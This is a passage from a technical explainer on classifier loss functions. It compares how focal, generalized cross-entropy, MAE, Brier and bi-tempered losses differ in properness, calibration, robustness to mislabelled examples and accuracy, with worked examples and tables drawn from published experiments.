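0.7 × g(r)/r = 0.3 × g(1 − r)/(1 − r).

At the truthful report, r = 0.7, the left side is g(0.7) = 0.24 and the right side is g(0.3) = 1.00. With cross-entropy, both would be 1. Focal loss weakens the upward pull from the photographs of dogs, because the network already classifies those fairly well, but leaves the downward pull from the photographs of cats as strong as it is with cross-entropy. With focal loss, the two sides are equal at r = 0.58.

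Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two classes, its best report is always underconfident unless the classes are equally likely or one is certain. They also proved that the best report always ranks the classes in the right order, so a classifier that reached it would make as few mistakes as possible. GCE's best report also ranks them correctly, since raising probabilities to a positive power keeps their order.

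Focal loss can lead to overconfidence when there are many classes and the highest reported probability is small, although it is usually described as a guard against overconfidence. When the highest reported probability is above 0.5, it is lower than the true probability. The overconfident case can be shown with the formula for recovering the true probabilities from the best report, the one that minimizes expected focal loss. With 1,000 classes and γ = 2, if one class has a true probability of 0.084 and the other 999 share the rest equally, the best report for that class is about 0.10.

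In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) split focal loss into a fixed sharpening function, which raises confidence, and a strictly proper loss applied to the result. Training with focal loss is equivalent to training with that proper loss on the sharpened probabilities and then removing the sharpening. With two classes, the sharpening is almost the same as multiplying the logits by 0.95γ + 0.85, or 2.75 when γ = 2. At very high confidence the multiplier approaches γ + 1, the same exponent that slows the growth of confidence under focal loss.

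### Flooring the logarithm

MAE, GCE and focal loss each depend only on p, the probability given to the correct class. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 1979 proof by Bernardo that, with three or more classes, any proper loss of this kind is equivalent to the log loss, so none of the three is strictly proper. Because the log loss is unbounded, the result also rules out every other bounded loss that depends on p alone. The Brier and spherical losses are bounded but can be strictly proper because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong classes. The restriction doesn't apply with two classes, since p then determines the other probability.

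The theorem also rules out an obvious way of bounding cross-entropy, which is to put a floor under the probability inside the logarithm. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to forecast events. It mostly uses the Brier loss but also considers a log loss with a floor of 0.001. In the notation used here, that loss is −log max(p, 0.001), with a maximum of 6.9.

Their counterexample has two outcomes, A and B, where B has a true probability δ below the floor, for example δ = 0.0005. If B happens, the loss is 6.9 whether the forecaster reports 0.0005 or 0 for B. But reporting 0 for B means reporting 1 for A, so the loss is zero if A happens. The expected loss is therefore 0.00345 for reporting 0 and 0.00395 for reporting the true probability, so the floored loss is not proper.

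The problem extends somewhat above the floor. If B has a true probability of 0.002, the best report for it is still zero, because the saving when A happens outweighs the extra loss when B does. Reporting the true probability is best only when it is above about 0.0027, roughly e times the floor. For most purposes this is a small distortion. A floor of 0.1, however, would limit the loss to 2.3, close to the maximum of the Brier loss, and the best report would be zero for every outcome with a true probability below about 0.24.

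A minimum softmax probability of 0.001 also limits cross-entropy to 6.9, but it doesn't favour false certainty. If B's probability is 0.0005, the best report is 0.001, the closest value the network can output.

### The bi-tempered logistic loss

GCE can be made proper without raising its maximum. Amid, Warmuth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences*, whose loss has two adjustable numbers that they call temperatures. The temperature t₁ changes the logarithm, and the loss is bounded when t₁ is at least 0 and less than 1. Writing q for 1 − t₁ and rᵢ for the reported probability of class i, the loss is

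(1 − p^q)/q − (1 − Σ rᵢ^(1 + q))/(1 + q).

The part before the minus sign is GCE. The rest depends on all the reported probabilities, and it restores properness. To see why, collect the terms of the expected loss that involve one class with true probability ηᵢ. They are −ηᵢ rᵢ^q/q + rᵢ^(1 + q)/(1 + q), and their slope in rᵢ is

rᵢ^(q − 1) × (rᵢ − ηᵢ).

The derivative is negative below ηᵢ and positive above it, so each class's term in the expected loss is lowest at the true probability. Because the true probabilities add up to 1, all the terms can reach their minimums at once. The bi-tempered loss is therefore strictly proper throughout its bounded range.

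The bi-tempered loss has the same maximum as GCE, 1/q. With t₁ = 0.3, that maximum is 1.43 for both losses, but in the dog example the reported probability that minimizes expected loss is 0.7 under the bi-tempered loss and 0.94 under GCE. At t₁ = 0 the bi-tempered loss is half the Brier loss, and as t₁ approaches 1 it becomes cross-entropy. Amid and colleagues draw the same contrast between the bi-tempered loss and an earlier two-temperature loss, which lacks the extra term and which they show is not proper.

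The other temperature, t₂, replaces softmax with a function whose probabilities fall more slowly as the logits move apart. This doesn't affect properness, which concerns the probabilities and not how the network computes them. But applying an ordinary softmax to the trained network's logits will give the wrong probabilities.

### What a bound changes among proper losses

If a loss is proper, its behaviour near p = 0 constrains its behaviour near p = 1. Take two classes and a smooth loss ℓ(p) that treats them alike. For the truth to be the best report, the slope of ηℓ(r) + (1 − η)ℓ(1 − r) must be zero at r = η, so

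η × ℓ′(η) = (1 − η) × ℓ′(1 − η).

With η = 0.99, the slope at p = 0.99 is therefore 1/99 of the slope at p = 0.01. If the size of the slope never falls below some positive c as p approaches 1, as with cross-entropy, then near p = 0 it must be at least about c/p, and the loss grows without limit, at least as fast as −c log p. A bounded proper loss can't grow without limit, so its slope must come arbitrarily close to zero near p = 1.

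This qualifies the earlier finding that whether a loss has a maximum doesn't predict how fast confidence grows. MAE and GCE are bounded and raise confidence as fast as cross-entropy does, but they can do both only because they are improper. In the one-parameter model of the margin, the exponent a is 1 for cross-entropy, 2 for the Brier and spherical losses, and 1 + q for the bi-tempered loss. Among proper losses, then, a bound does weaken the push on examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, though for the bi-tempered loss the weakening can be slight when q is small.

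A bound also changes the cost of a wrong report. The next table gives the extra expected loss, compared with reporting the truth, when the true probability is 0.7:

| Report | Cross-entropy | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.059 |
| 0.9999 | 2.15 | 0.18 | 0.062 |

If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from it. Cross-entropy penalizes the overconfident report almost twice as heavily as the underconfident one, the Brier loss penalizes them equally, and the spherical loss penalizes the overconfident one less. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* proves a more general version of this reversal between the logarithmic and spherical losses. As the report approaches certainty, its penalty grows without limit under cross-entropy but levels off under the two bounded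 losses. So when labels are uncertain, cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence the most of the three, though its critics might lead one to expect the opposite.

Proper losses can rank even perfectly calibrated forecasters differently, because properness determines only which report is best, not how to rank the others. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters that the Brier and spherical losses rank differently.

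### From the best report to a trained network

Each of these reports is best when the loss is averaged over the whole population of possible inputs. A training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label, so the recorded frequency of "dog" for that photograph is 1 or 0, and the best report on the training data is that same 1 or 0.

Suppose a training set contains 100 blurred photographs, 70 labelled "dog" and 30 labelled "cat". A network that can't tell them apart minimises cross-entropy by giving "dog" a probability of 0.7 for every photograph. A network large enough to memorise each one can reduce the loss further by giving "dog" a probability near 1 for the 70 and near 0 for the 30. If it is as confident on new photographs of this kind, it will be badly overconfident, since no classifier can be right on more than 70% of them. Cross-entropy is strictly proper in both cases.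 Focal loss has the same problem, because it is also minimised by a prediction of certainty when the label is certain.

A model can also be miscalibrated without memorising its training data. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) quote the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library, as saying that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions because it directly optimises the log loss. They answer with a counterexample that assumes unlimited data. Each input is a single number x. Half the inputs belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3.

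The true probability of class 1 is 0.5 everywhere between −1 and 1. But logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the best such curve rises from about 0.2 to about 0.8 over that interval. Where the predicted probability is 0.7, class 1 occurs half the time. A model that always output 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have higher cross-entropy.

The S-shaped curve cannot correct its own outputs. Błasiok and colleagues show that, for two classes and any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such correction lowers its expected loss. A correction here is any function that replaces reported probabilities with others. For example, if inputs with a reported probability of 0.7 belong to class 1 only half the time, changing 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the loss. If every reported probability already matches the frequency of class 1, properness guarantees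 that no correction helps.

Real networks are at best nearly calibrated, so they also prove an approximate version. It allows only gentle corrections, meaning that the size of the correction changes no faster than the report itself. Let G be the largest reduction in expected squared loss, (label − report)², that such a correction can achieve. Let E be the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average product of the prediction error, label minus report, and any gently varying function of the report with values between −1 and 1. Then

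E² ≤ G ≤ 2E.

A predictor that reports 0.94 for every input when the true probability is 0.7 has a smooth calibration error of 0.24. Subtracting 0.24 from every report lowers the squared loss from 0.2676 to 0.21, a reduction of 0.0576, or 0.24². In general, a small G guarantees a small calibration error, and a large G means the predictor is miscalibrated.

For cross-entropy the result needs an adjustment, because the loss has no maximum. If a predictor reports almost zero for something that happens once in a thousand cases, its calibration error is only about 0.001, but correcting the report can reduce cross-entropy by an arbitrarily large amount. Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply the corrections to the logits and limit each change to 4, which gives a similar two-sided result. Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster's calibration error under the Brier loss shrinks to zero, it also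 shrinks to zero under every bounded proper loss. They have to exclude the log loss because it is unbounded.

How far this applies to deep networks is partly conjecture. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a few extra layers could imitate any gentle correction to a network's outputs, so a network trained until no such correction would reduce its loss should be close to calibrated. But their argument concerns loss on the population, and training only removes these gains on the training set. They suggest that this is why older image classifiers, which memorised small datasets, were poorly calibrated, while newer models trained on enormous datasets often are not. The success of temperature scaling on Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network is consistent with this explanation.

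The same distinction explains how an improper loss can give better probabilities on new data than a proper one. Komisarenko and Kull argue that focal loss makes a network underconfident on its training set, and that this offsets the overconfidence that appears on test data. They report that networks trained with cross-entropy often need a temperature between 1.5 and 3, while the best temperature after focal loss is frequently close to 1. The sizes of the two errors are at least compatible, since focal loss with γ = 2 leaves out a sharpening factor of about 2.75. But nothing in the loss ensures that they cancel. The γ that gives the best calibration varies widely between datasets, and in one earlier study they cite it was 10.

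## How does a bound change learning from hard or mislabelled examples, and accuracy on new data?

Training uses only the slope of a loss, never its height, so a maximum matters only through its effect on the slope. For a badly misclassified example that effect is large. With two classes, p depends only on the margin m, and it changes with m at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying that rate by the slope of each loss in p gives the size of its slope in the margin:

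- Cross-entropy: 1/p × p(1 − p) = 1 − p
- MAE: 2 × p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)
- GCE: p^(q − 1) × p(1 − p) = p^q × (1 − p)
- Brier loss: 4(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = 4p(1 − p)²

| Loss | Maximum | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MAE | 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.00006 |
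| Brier loss | 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |

When the network gives the labelled class a probability p of 0.01, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the margin is 50 times as large as that of MAE and 25 times as large as that of GCE or the Brier loss. The cross-entropy gradient grows with the size of the mistake, up to a limit of 1. The bounded losses have their largest gradients on examples the network is unsure about (at p = 0.5 for MAE, 0.41 for GCE and 0.33 for the Brier loss) and gradients close to zero on confident mistakes.

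### Why a bounded loss cannot be convex

Every bounded loss has to flatten out like this. A loss that is convex in the margin never gets flatter as the margin falls. If its slope has size 0.02 at some margin, each further drop of 1,000 in the margin adds at least 20 to the loss, so the loss grows without limit. The only bounded convex loss is therefore a constant. This holds for any number of classes, because the same argument applies along every straight line through the space of logits.

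The slope of a bounded loss cannot stay above any fixed positive number as the margin falls. MAE, for example, is 1 at a margin of zero and never exceeds 2, so it can rise by at most 1 however far the margin falls below zero.

Convexity helps training because a convex function is flat only at its lowest value. A bounded loss, by contrast, is almost flat for confidently misclassified examples. Deep networks get only part of the benefit of convexity, since even cross-entropy isn't convex in their weights.

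The slope can also shrink towards zero as p falls, even when the loss has no maximum. *Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (Martinez and Stiefelhagen, 2018) divides the slope of cross-entropy by (1 − log p)^α. With α = 1, the slope in the margin at p = 0.01 is 0.18 instead of 0.99. The loss is then log(1 − log p), which has no upper limit but is only 2.7 at p = 0.000001. When α is above 1, the loss has a maximum of 1/(α − 1).

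### Wrong labels

Suppose a network recognises dogs well, but one photograph of a dog is labelled "cat". The network gives that label a probability of 0.01, as it might if it had confidently misclassified a correctly labelled photograph. Under cross-entropy, the mislabelled photograph pulls towards "cat" with a strength of 0.99, while a correctly labelled dog with p = 0.99 pulls towards "dog" with a strength of 0.01, so it takes 99 such dogs to balance the wrong label. It takes four under GCE with q = 0.7 and one under MAE.

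The bounded Brier loss also needs 99 correctly labelled photographs to balance one mislabelled one. Its slope is small for the mislabelled photograph, but even smaller for the correctly labelled ones. The same ratio holds for any smooth proper loss that treats the two classes alike, because properness requires the slope at p = 0.99 to be 1/99 of the slope at p = 0.01. Bounding the loss does reduce the influence of a wrong label relative to examples the network is unsure about. Reducing it relative to correctly labelled examples on which the network is equally confident requires a loss that no longer makes truthful probabilities optimal, such as MAE or GCE.

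Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a condition under which wrong labels don't change the best classifier. The condition is that the loss is symmetric, meaning that for any prediction, its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant. MAE is symmetric because its value for a label with predicted probability p is 2(1 − p), and since the probabilities add up to 1, the K values always add up to 2K − 2. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric. With two classes, its values add up to 1.39 when both probabilities are 0.5, and to 4.6 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

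Their main theorem assumes uniform noise, meaning that every label has the same chance η of being wrong and that all the wrong labels are equally likely. Let R be a classifier's expected loss on clean labels. On noisy labels, the classifier incurs its ordinary loss with probability 1 − η. Otherwise it incurs the loss for one of the other K − 1 labels, and those losses add up to C minus the ordinary loss. The expected loss on noisy labels is therefore

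(1 − η)R + η(C − R)/(K − 1) = ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))R.

The term ηC/(K − 1) is the same for every classifier. If η is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of R is positive, so the classifier with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones. With ten classes, this holds for any noise rate below 90%.

The guarantees are weaker for less regular noise. If the noise rate depends on the true class, the proof requires that some classifier reach a clean loss of exactly zero, that each wrong label be less common than the correct one, and that no single loss exceed C/(K − 1), a limit MAE satisfies. If the rate varies from input to input but all wrong labels are still equally likely, the guarantee is exact only when the best clean loss is zero. Otherwise, the clean loss can be up to 1/(1 − Kη/(K − 1)) times the best clean loss, where η is now the highest noise rate.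 With ten classes and a highest rate of 80%, that factor is nine.

The theorem concerns expected loss with unlimited data, where a flexible enough network trained with cross-entropy would also cope with uniform noise. With ten classes, 40% noise and unambiguous photographs, expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives a probability of 0.6 to the correct class and 0.044 to each of the others, so its top class is still right. On a finite training set, a network can bring either loss close to zero by memorising every label, including the wrong ones. MAE's practical advantage probably arises during training, because its gradient is too small for the network to easily memorise labels that it confidently predicts against.

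A loss can tolerate label noise without having a maximum. A symmetric loss, whose values over all possible labels add up to a constant C, can't exceed C if it is never negative, but it can be unbounded if it takes negative values. One example with two classes is the unhinged loss, 1 − m, where m is the margin. Changing the label turns it into 1 + m, so the two values add up to 2. Ghosh and colleagues list it among the losses robust to uniform noise. It is convex but has no lowest value, so training needs some other way to limit the logits. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) reports that with more than two classes, only one non-trivial loss is convex, symmetric and non-increasing, provided that it treats all classes alike.

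### Underfitting with many classes

A loss depends only on the prediction and the recorded label, so a wrong label and a correct one that the network hasn't learned yet can produce the same loss. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so every training example initially looks like a confident error. The slopes in the correct logit match those in the table above, at 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.02 for MAE. With 1,000 classes, MAE's slope starts at 0.002.

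Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, compared cross-entropy with MAE, a bounded loss, on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. A network trained with cross-entropy reached a test accuracy of 39.92% after seven epochs, while the same design trained with MAE never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 epochs. Small steps alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because the Adam optimiser they used largely compensates for uniformly small gradients. A more likely explanation is that MAE gives hard examples too little weight relative to easier ones. An example whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.5 produces a gradient at that class's logit 25 times as large as one with a probability of 0.01, so training concentrates on examples the network has already partly learned.

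They proposed GCE as a compromise. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so a larger q gives more protection against wrong labels and makes hard examples harder to learn. They also proved how much protection each q guarantees. Under uniform noise, the classifier with the lowest GCE on noisy labels has a clean GCE that exceeds the best possible by at most

η(K^(1 − q) − 1) / (q(K − 1 − ηK)).

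With ten classes and 40% noise, this is zero for q = 1, 0.11 for q = 0.7 and 5.6 for q = 0.1. With 80% noise and q = 0.7 it rises to 1.14, which is a weak guarantee because the loss itself never exceeds 1.43.

Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version that is constant whenever p is below a threshold, which they set at 0.5, so examples below it have no effect on the weights. Using this version from the start would discard nearly the whole training set, because an untrained network with ten classes has p near 0.1. They therefore alternated between training the network and reselecting which examples to leave out.

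### Newer losses for noisy labels

Wang and colleagues measure how far a loss departs from MAE by its variation ratio, which is the largest magnitude of its slope in p divided by the smallest. The ratio is 1 for MAE and infinite for cross-entropy and GCE. They make cross-entropy's ratio finite by adding a constant a inside the logarithm. The resulting loss, −log(p + a), which they call variation cross-entropy (VCE), has a ratio of (1 + a)/a.

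They prove that such a loss tolerates noise if its ratio is no larger than the probability of the correct label divided by the probability of the most common wrong label. With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, the limit is 0.2/0.089 = 2.25, so a must be at least 0.8. Below the limit, the expected loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 1 to the most likely class, as it is under MAE.

Wang and colleagues argue that GCE still overfits wrong labels because its slope in p approaches infinity as p approaches zero. But the slope in the margin approaches zero for both losses, and does so faster for VCE. At p = 0.000001, it is 0.000001 for VCE with a = 1 and 0.00006 for GCE, so a weaker form of their argument still holds.

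The experiments on CIFAR-100 used a 34-layer network and uniform noise. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after the last epoch, averaged over three runs. The combined loss adds normalised cross-entropy, which is cross-entropy divided by its sum over all possible labels and is also bounded.

| Loss | Clean | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.0 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 23.3 | 8.0 |
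| GCE | 64.1 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 46.3 | 19.8 |
| VCE | not reported | 65.4 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 33.0 |
| VCE + normalised cross-entropy | 72.5 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 57.6 | 30.2 |

With 100 classes, GCE is seven points less accurate than cross-entropy on clean labels but 20 points more accurate at 40% noise. The combined loss achieves this gain without losing accuracy on clean labels, so a bounded loss need not underfit 100 classes. Both losses also do better than cross-entropy when the mistakes are made by people. On a version of CIFAR-10 with the worst of several human labels for each image, cross-entropy reached 62.0%, GCE 77.8% and the combined loss 81.3%. But on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class, GCE reached only 69.1%, against 73.7% for cross-entropy.

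In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026), Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues attribute GCE's underfitting to its lack of convexity, which results from using the same softmax for every value of q. They replace softmax with a function matched to q, derived by minimising the expected GCE under the worst distribution compatible with averages from the training data. The resulting training loss is convex in the logits.

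By the argument above, this loss can't be bounded. For two classes, it is zero once the margin m exceeds 1/q and −m once the margin falls below −1/q, so the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 1 for confident errors. Yet the loss resists noise about as well as GCE. The next table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-100, again with a 34-layer network and uniform noise. The accuracies are averages over five runs, and the exponent was tuned for both versions of GCE. The MAE in the table is also a convex version.

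| Loss | Clean | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 64.7 | 52.5 | 42.3 |
| GCE | 64.8 | 56.7 | 51.4 |
| Minimax GCE | 64.4 | 58.9 | 52.7 |
| Convex MAE | 62.2 | 57.6 | 42.0 |

On CIFAR-10, GCE and minimax GCE were within half a point of each other at every noise rate. Bondugula and colleagues suggest that the method reduces the influence of probably mislabelled examples, but under their formulas it does so only for moderate errors. Neither a maximum on the loss nor a slope that fades as errors grow can explain these results.

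Experiments by Martinez and Stiefelhagen also suggest that a bound is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness to wrong labels. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-100 after replacing 60% of the labels at random. Cross-entropy reached 44.1% accuracy. Their tamed loss reached 51.6% with α = 1, where it is unbounded, and 53.8% with α = 1.5, where its maximum is 2. The Brier loss, which is bounded and proper, reached 42.5%, and at 80% noise it was five points below cross-entropy. They kept training settings designed for cross-entropy, which may have put the Brier loss at a disadvantage. Still, its result fits the calculation that one wrong label outweighs 99 confident correct ones under both the Brier loss and cross-entropy.

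The advantage of a noise-tolerant loss over cross-entropy also depends on when training stops. Wang and colleagues report accuracy after the last epoch, whereas Bondugula and colleagues report it at the epoch with the best accuracy on noisy validation labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, GCE scored 83.7% in the first paper and 83.8% in the second, while cross-entropy scored 58.5% and 77.3%. Cross-entropy may have scored lower in the first paper because the network memorised wrong labels late in training, but the two papers used different networks, so stopping time may not explain the whole difference.

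### Accuracy with clean labels

When the labels are correct, a loss that responds strongly to confident errors is mostly useful, and the case against cross-entropy is much weaker. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* compares losses from one family on clean data, using a 34-layer network and the best of three initial step sizes for each loss. One of them, the sum-exponential loss, equals 1/p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so it grows far faster than cross-entropy as p approaches zero.

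| Loss | Maximum | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-exponential | none | 87.4% | 57.9% |
| Cross-entropy | none | 92.6% | 70.9% |
| GCE, q = 0.5 | 2 | 92.0% | 69.9% |
| MAE (halved) | 1 | 90.4% | 9.0% |

Accuracy is highest with cross-entropy and falls on either side of it. MAE is nearly as accurate as cross-entropy with ten classes but fails with 100. The convex MAE of Bondugula and colleagues reached 62.2% on the same 100-class dataset, which suggests that MAE's plateau causes the failure, although the two papers' training settings differ.

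The best-known challenge to cross-entropy on clean data is *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020). Hui and Belkin trained ten network designs on language, speech and image tasks and averaged five runs for each task. By their count, the square loss was at least as accurate as cross-entropy in 22 of 28 tasks, including 12 of 14 language tasks and seven of eight speech tasks. Cross-entropy was slightly more accurate on images.

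Most of the differences were small. One of the larger ones was on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where one design scored 73.2% with the square loss and 69.4% with cross-entropy. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a design called EfficientNet scored 74.6% with the square loss and 77.0% with cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin took nearly all their settings from work that had tuned them for cross-entropy, so the square loss might do better with settings tuned for it.

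These results aren't evidence for bounded losses, because the square loss in this study has no maximum. Hui and Belkin call it the Brier score, but they removed the softmax, which seemed to impede training, and applied the loss to the raw outputs. They also rescaled the loss for most tasks with 42 or more classes. With 1,000 classes, they set the target for the correct class to 30 instead of 1 and gave its squared error 15 times the weight of each other class's.

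The slope of the square loss grows in proportion to the error. If the target is 1, the slope at an output of −10 is 11 times as large as at an output of 0. The square loss therefore puts even more weight on large errors than cross-entropy does, while a bound would reduce that weight. The square loss still generalised well. This shows that cross-entropy isn't necessary for high accuracy, and it is evidence against the idea that an unbounded loss generalises poorly when the labels are clean.

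### Generalisation bounds

Theory offers another reason to prefer a bounded loss. A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how far a classifier's expected loss on new data can exceed its average loss on a sample. For a single classifier chosen before seeing the sample, and a loss between 0 and B, the standard result is that with probability 1 − δ the excess is at most

B × √(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

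where n is the number of examples. The guarantee needs B because a sample can miss rare disasters. If one input in a million has a loss of a million and all the others have a loss of zero, the expected loss is 1, but a sample of 50,000 inputs has a 95% chance of showing an average of zero.

For a trained network, the guarantee also has to account for the choice of weights. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, by Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), does this with PAC-Bayes theory, which considers a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. The usual PAC-Bayes results assume a loss between 0 and 1, so cross-entropy must first be bounded, for example by setting a minimum predicted probability, and then rescaled.

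That difficulty doesn't show that cross-entropy generalises badly, because the expected loss may be small even when a proof gives no upper limit on it. Guarantees for unbounded losses also exist, and *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) cites two works on them. Such proofs replace the maximum with some other restriction on large losses. Limiting the logits also gives cross-entropy a maximum.

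More importantly, people usually want a guarantee about the error rate. This is the average of a loss that is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer, so it is bounded whatever loss trained the network. If a network trained with cross-entropy misclassifies 5% of 10,000 fresh test images, the formula above gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most 6.2%.

A consistency bound addresses a different question: if training brings the loss close to its minimum, how close is the error rate to its own minimum? *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* proves such bounds for the whole family. Let ε be the amount by which the expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. If the set of possible networks is rich enough to contain the best classifier, the excess error rate is at most:

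| Loss | Limit on excess error | 10 classes, ε = 0.001 | 100 classes, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | √(2ε) | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | √(2K^q × ε) | 10% | 22% |
| MAE (halved) | Kε | 1% | 10% |

Cross-entropy thus has a guarantee even though it has no maximum, and its limit doesn't depend on the number of classes. MAE has a better limit than cross-entropy when ε is below 2/K², because MAE's limit shrinks in proportion to ε, while cross-entropy's shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε. For less flexible networks, the limits contain a further term, which the paper's analysis suggests is smaller for GCE and MAE than for cross-entropy. The paper also proves that the cross-entropy limit can't be improved in general, but the proof doesn't cover GCE or MAE.

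The paper links MAE's low accuracy on CIFAR-100 to the factor K, but also notes that MAE is hard to optimise. The difficulty of optimisation seems the better explanation, because a consistency bound describes what happens when the loss is close to its minimum, and a network with 9% test accuracy probably never got that close.

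## Are networks trained with bounded losses better calibrated?

Bounding the loss doesn't by itself make a network better calibrated. In experiments that compare losses directly, the bounded Brier loss usually gives a lower ECE than cross-entropy, but MAE and GCE, which are also bounded, give a higher one. Focal loss, which is unbounded, often gives a lower ECE than all of them. Temperature scaling removes most of the difference between the Brier loss and cross-entropy. The apparent size of these differences depends a good deal on how researchers measure calibration.

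### What makes a comparison fair

ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated network. Chance makes the accuracy in each bin differ from the average confidence, and ECE includes every difference as miscalibration. For a bin of n predictions with accuracy a, the expected gap is about 0.8 × √(a(1 − a)/n). If a perfectly calibrated network spread its confidences evenly over 15 bins, its ECE would be about 1.2% on 10,000 test images and 5.4% on 500. This bias is smaller when most predictions are close to certain, because a(1 − a) is then close to zero. Even so, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two well-calibrated networks is little evidence that either is better calibrated.

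Binning can also hide errors that cancel each other out. With 15 bins, the highest one runs from 0.933 to 1. Suppose half of its predictions have a confidence of 0.94 and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 94% of the time. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.965, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that most of a trained network's predictions fall in the highest bins. They therefore also report a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions and another that covers the probabilities of all classes.

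Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add at most a network's error rate to its ECE. For a network that is 95% accurate, that limit is 5%, and an ECE of 4% is close to the worst that overconfidence can produce. The same ECE would be a good result for a network that is 60% accurate, where the limit is 40%.

An inaccurate network can also have a very low ECE, so ECE is informative only alongside accuracy. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) compared seven training methods on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The method with the lowest ECE, 0.57%, produced networks that classified only 19.6% of the test images correctly. Their accuracy was the same in all five runs, which suggests that they gave every photograph the same answer.

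Judging networks by one of the training losses favours the networks trained with that loss. ECE avoids this problem because none of the losses compared here minimises it directly. But researchers can choose the temperature in temperature scaling to minimise either cross-entropy or ECE on held-out data. Mukhoti and colleagues tried both and reported the results with temperatures chosen to minimise ECE, which made the rival methods look better.

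### Five losses on small training sets

The most direct comparison of bounded and unbounded losses is by Zhan and colleagues. They trained a 50-layer network from scratch on 2,000 or 5,000 images, for 200 epochs and with five random seeds, and changed only the loss. They used the two CIFAR datasets and Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes and somewhat larger photographs. They set q in GCE and γ in focal loss to the values recommended in the papers that introduced those losses, presumably q = 0.7 and γ = 2. They didn't apply temperature scaling, because they considered the datasets too small to set images aside for it.

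The table gives the average ECE in per cent, from 15 bins:

| Training set | Focal loss | Brier loss | Cross-entropy | MAE | GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 4.48 | 7.65 | 7.82 | 9.17 | 9.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | 11.05 | 14.38 | 14.82 | 16.00 | 17.77 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | 10.98 | 14.26 | 15.14 | 17.65 | 19.72 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 25.88 | 27.58 | 28.34 | 31.18 | 35.31 |
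| Mini-ImageNet, 5,000 images | 18.23 | 22.07 | 23.00 | 25.04 | 28.88 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 2,000 images | 30.39 | 32.55 | 32.94 | 34.49 | 35.83 |

The losses rank in the same order in all six rows. Focal loss, which is unbounded, has the lowest ECE. Cross-entropy, also unbounded, ranks third, behind the bounded Brier loss and ahead of two other bounded losses. The Brier loss has a lower ECE than cross-entropy in every row, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 points, which in most rows is no more than the usual variation between seeds. GCE's ECE is 1.8 to 7.0 points higher than cross-entropy's.

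Part of the difference comes from accuracy. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives its average confidence. If it is underconfident in some bins, the sum is an upper limit. For the 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, in per cent:

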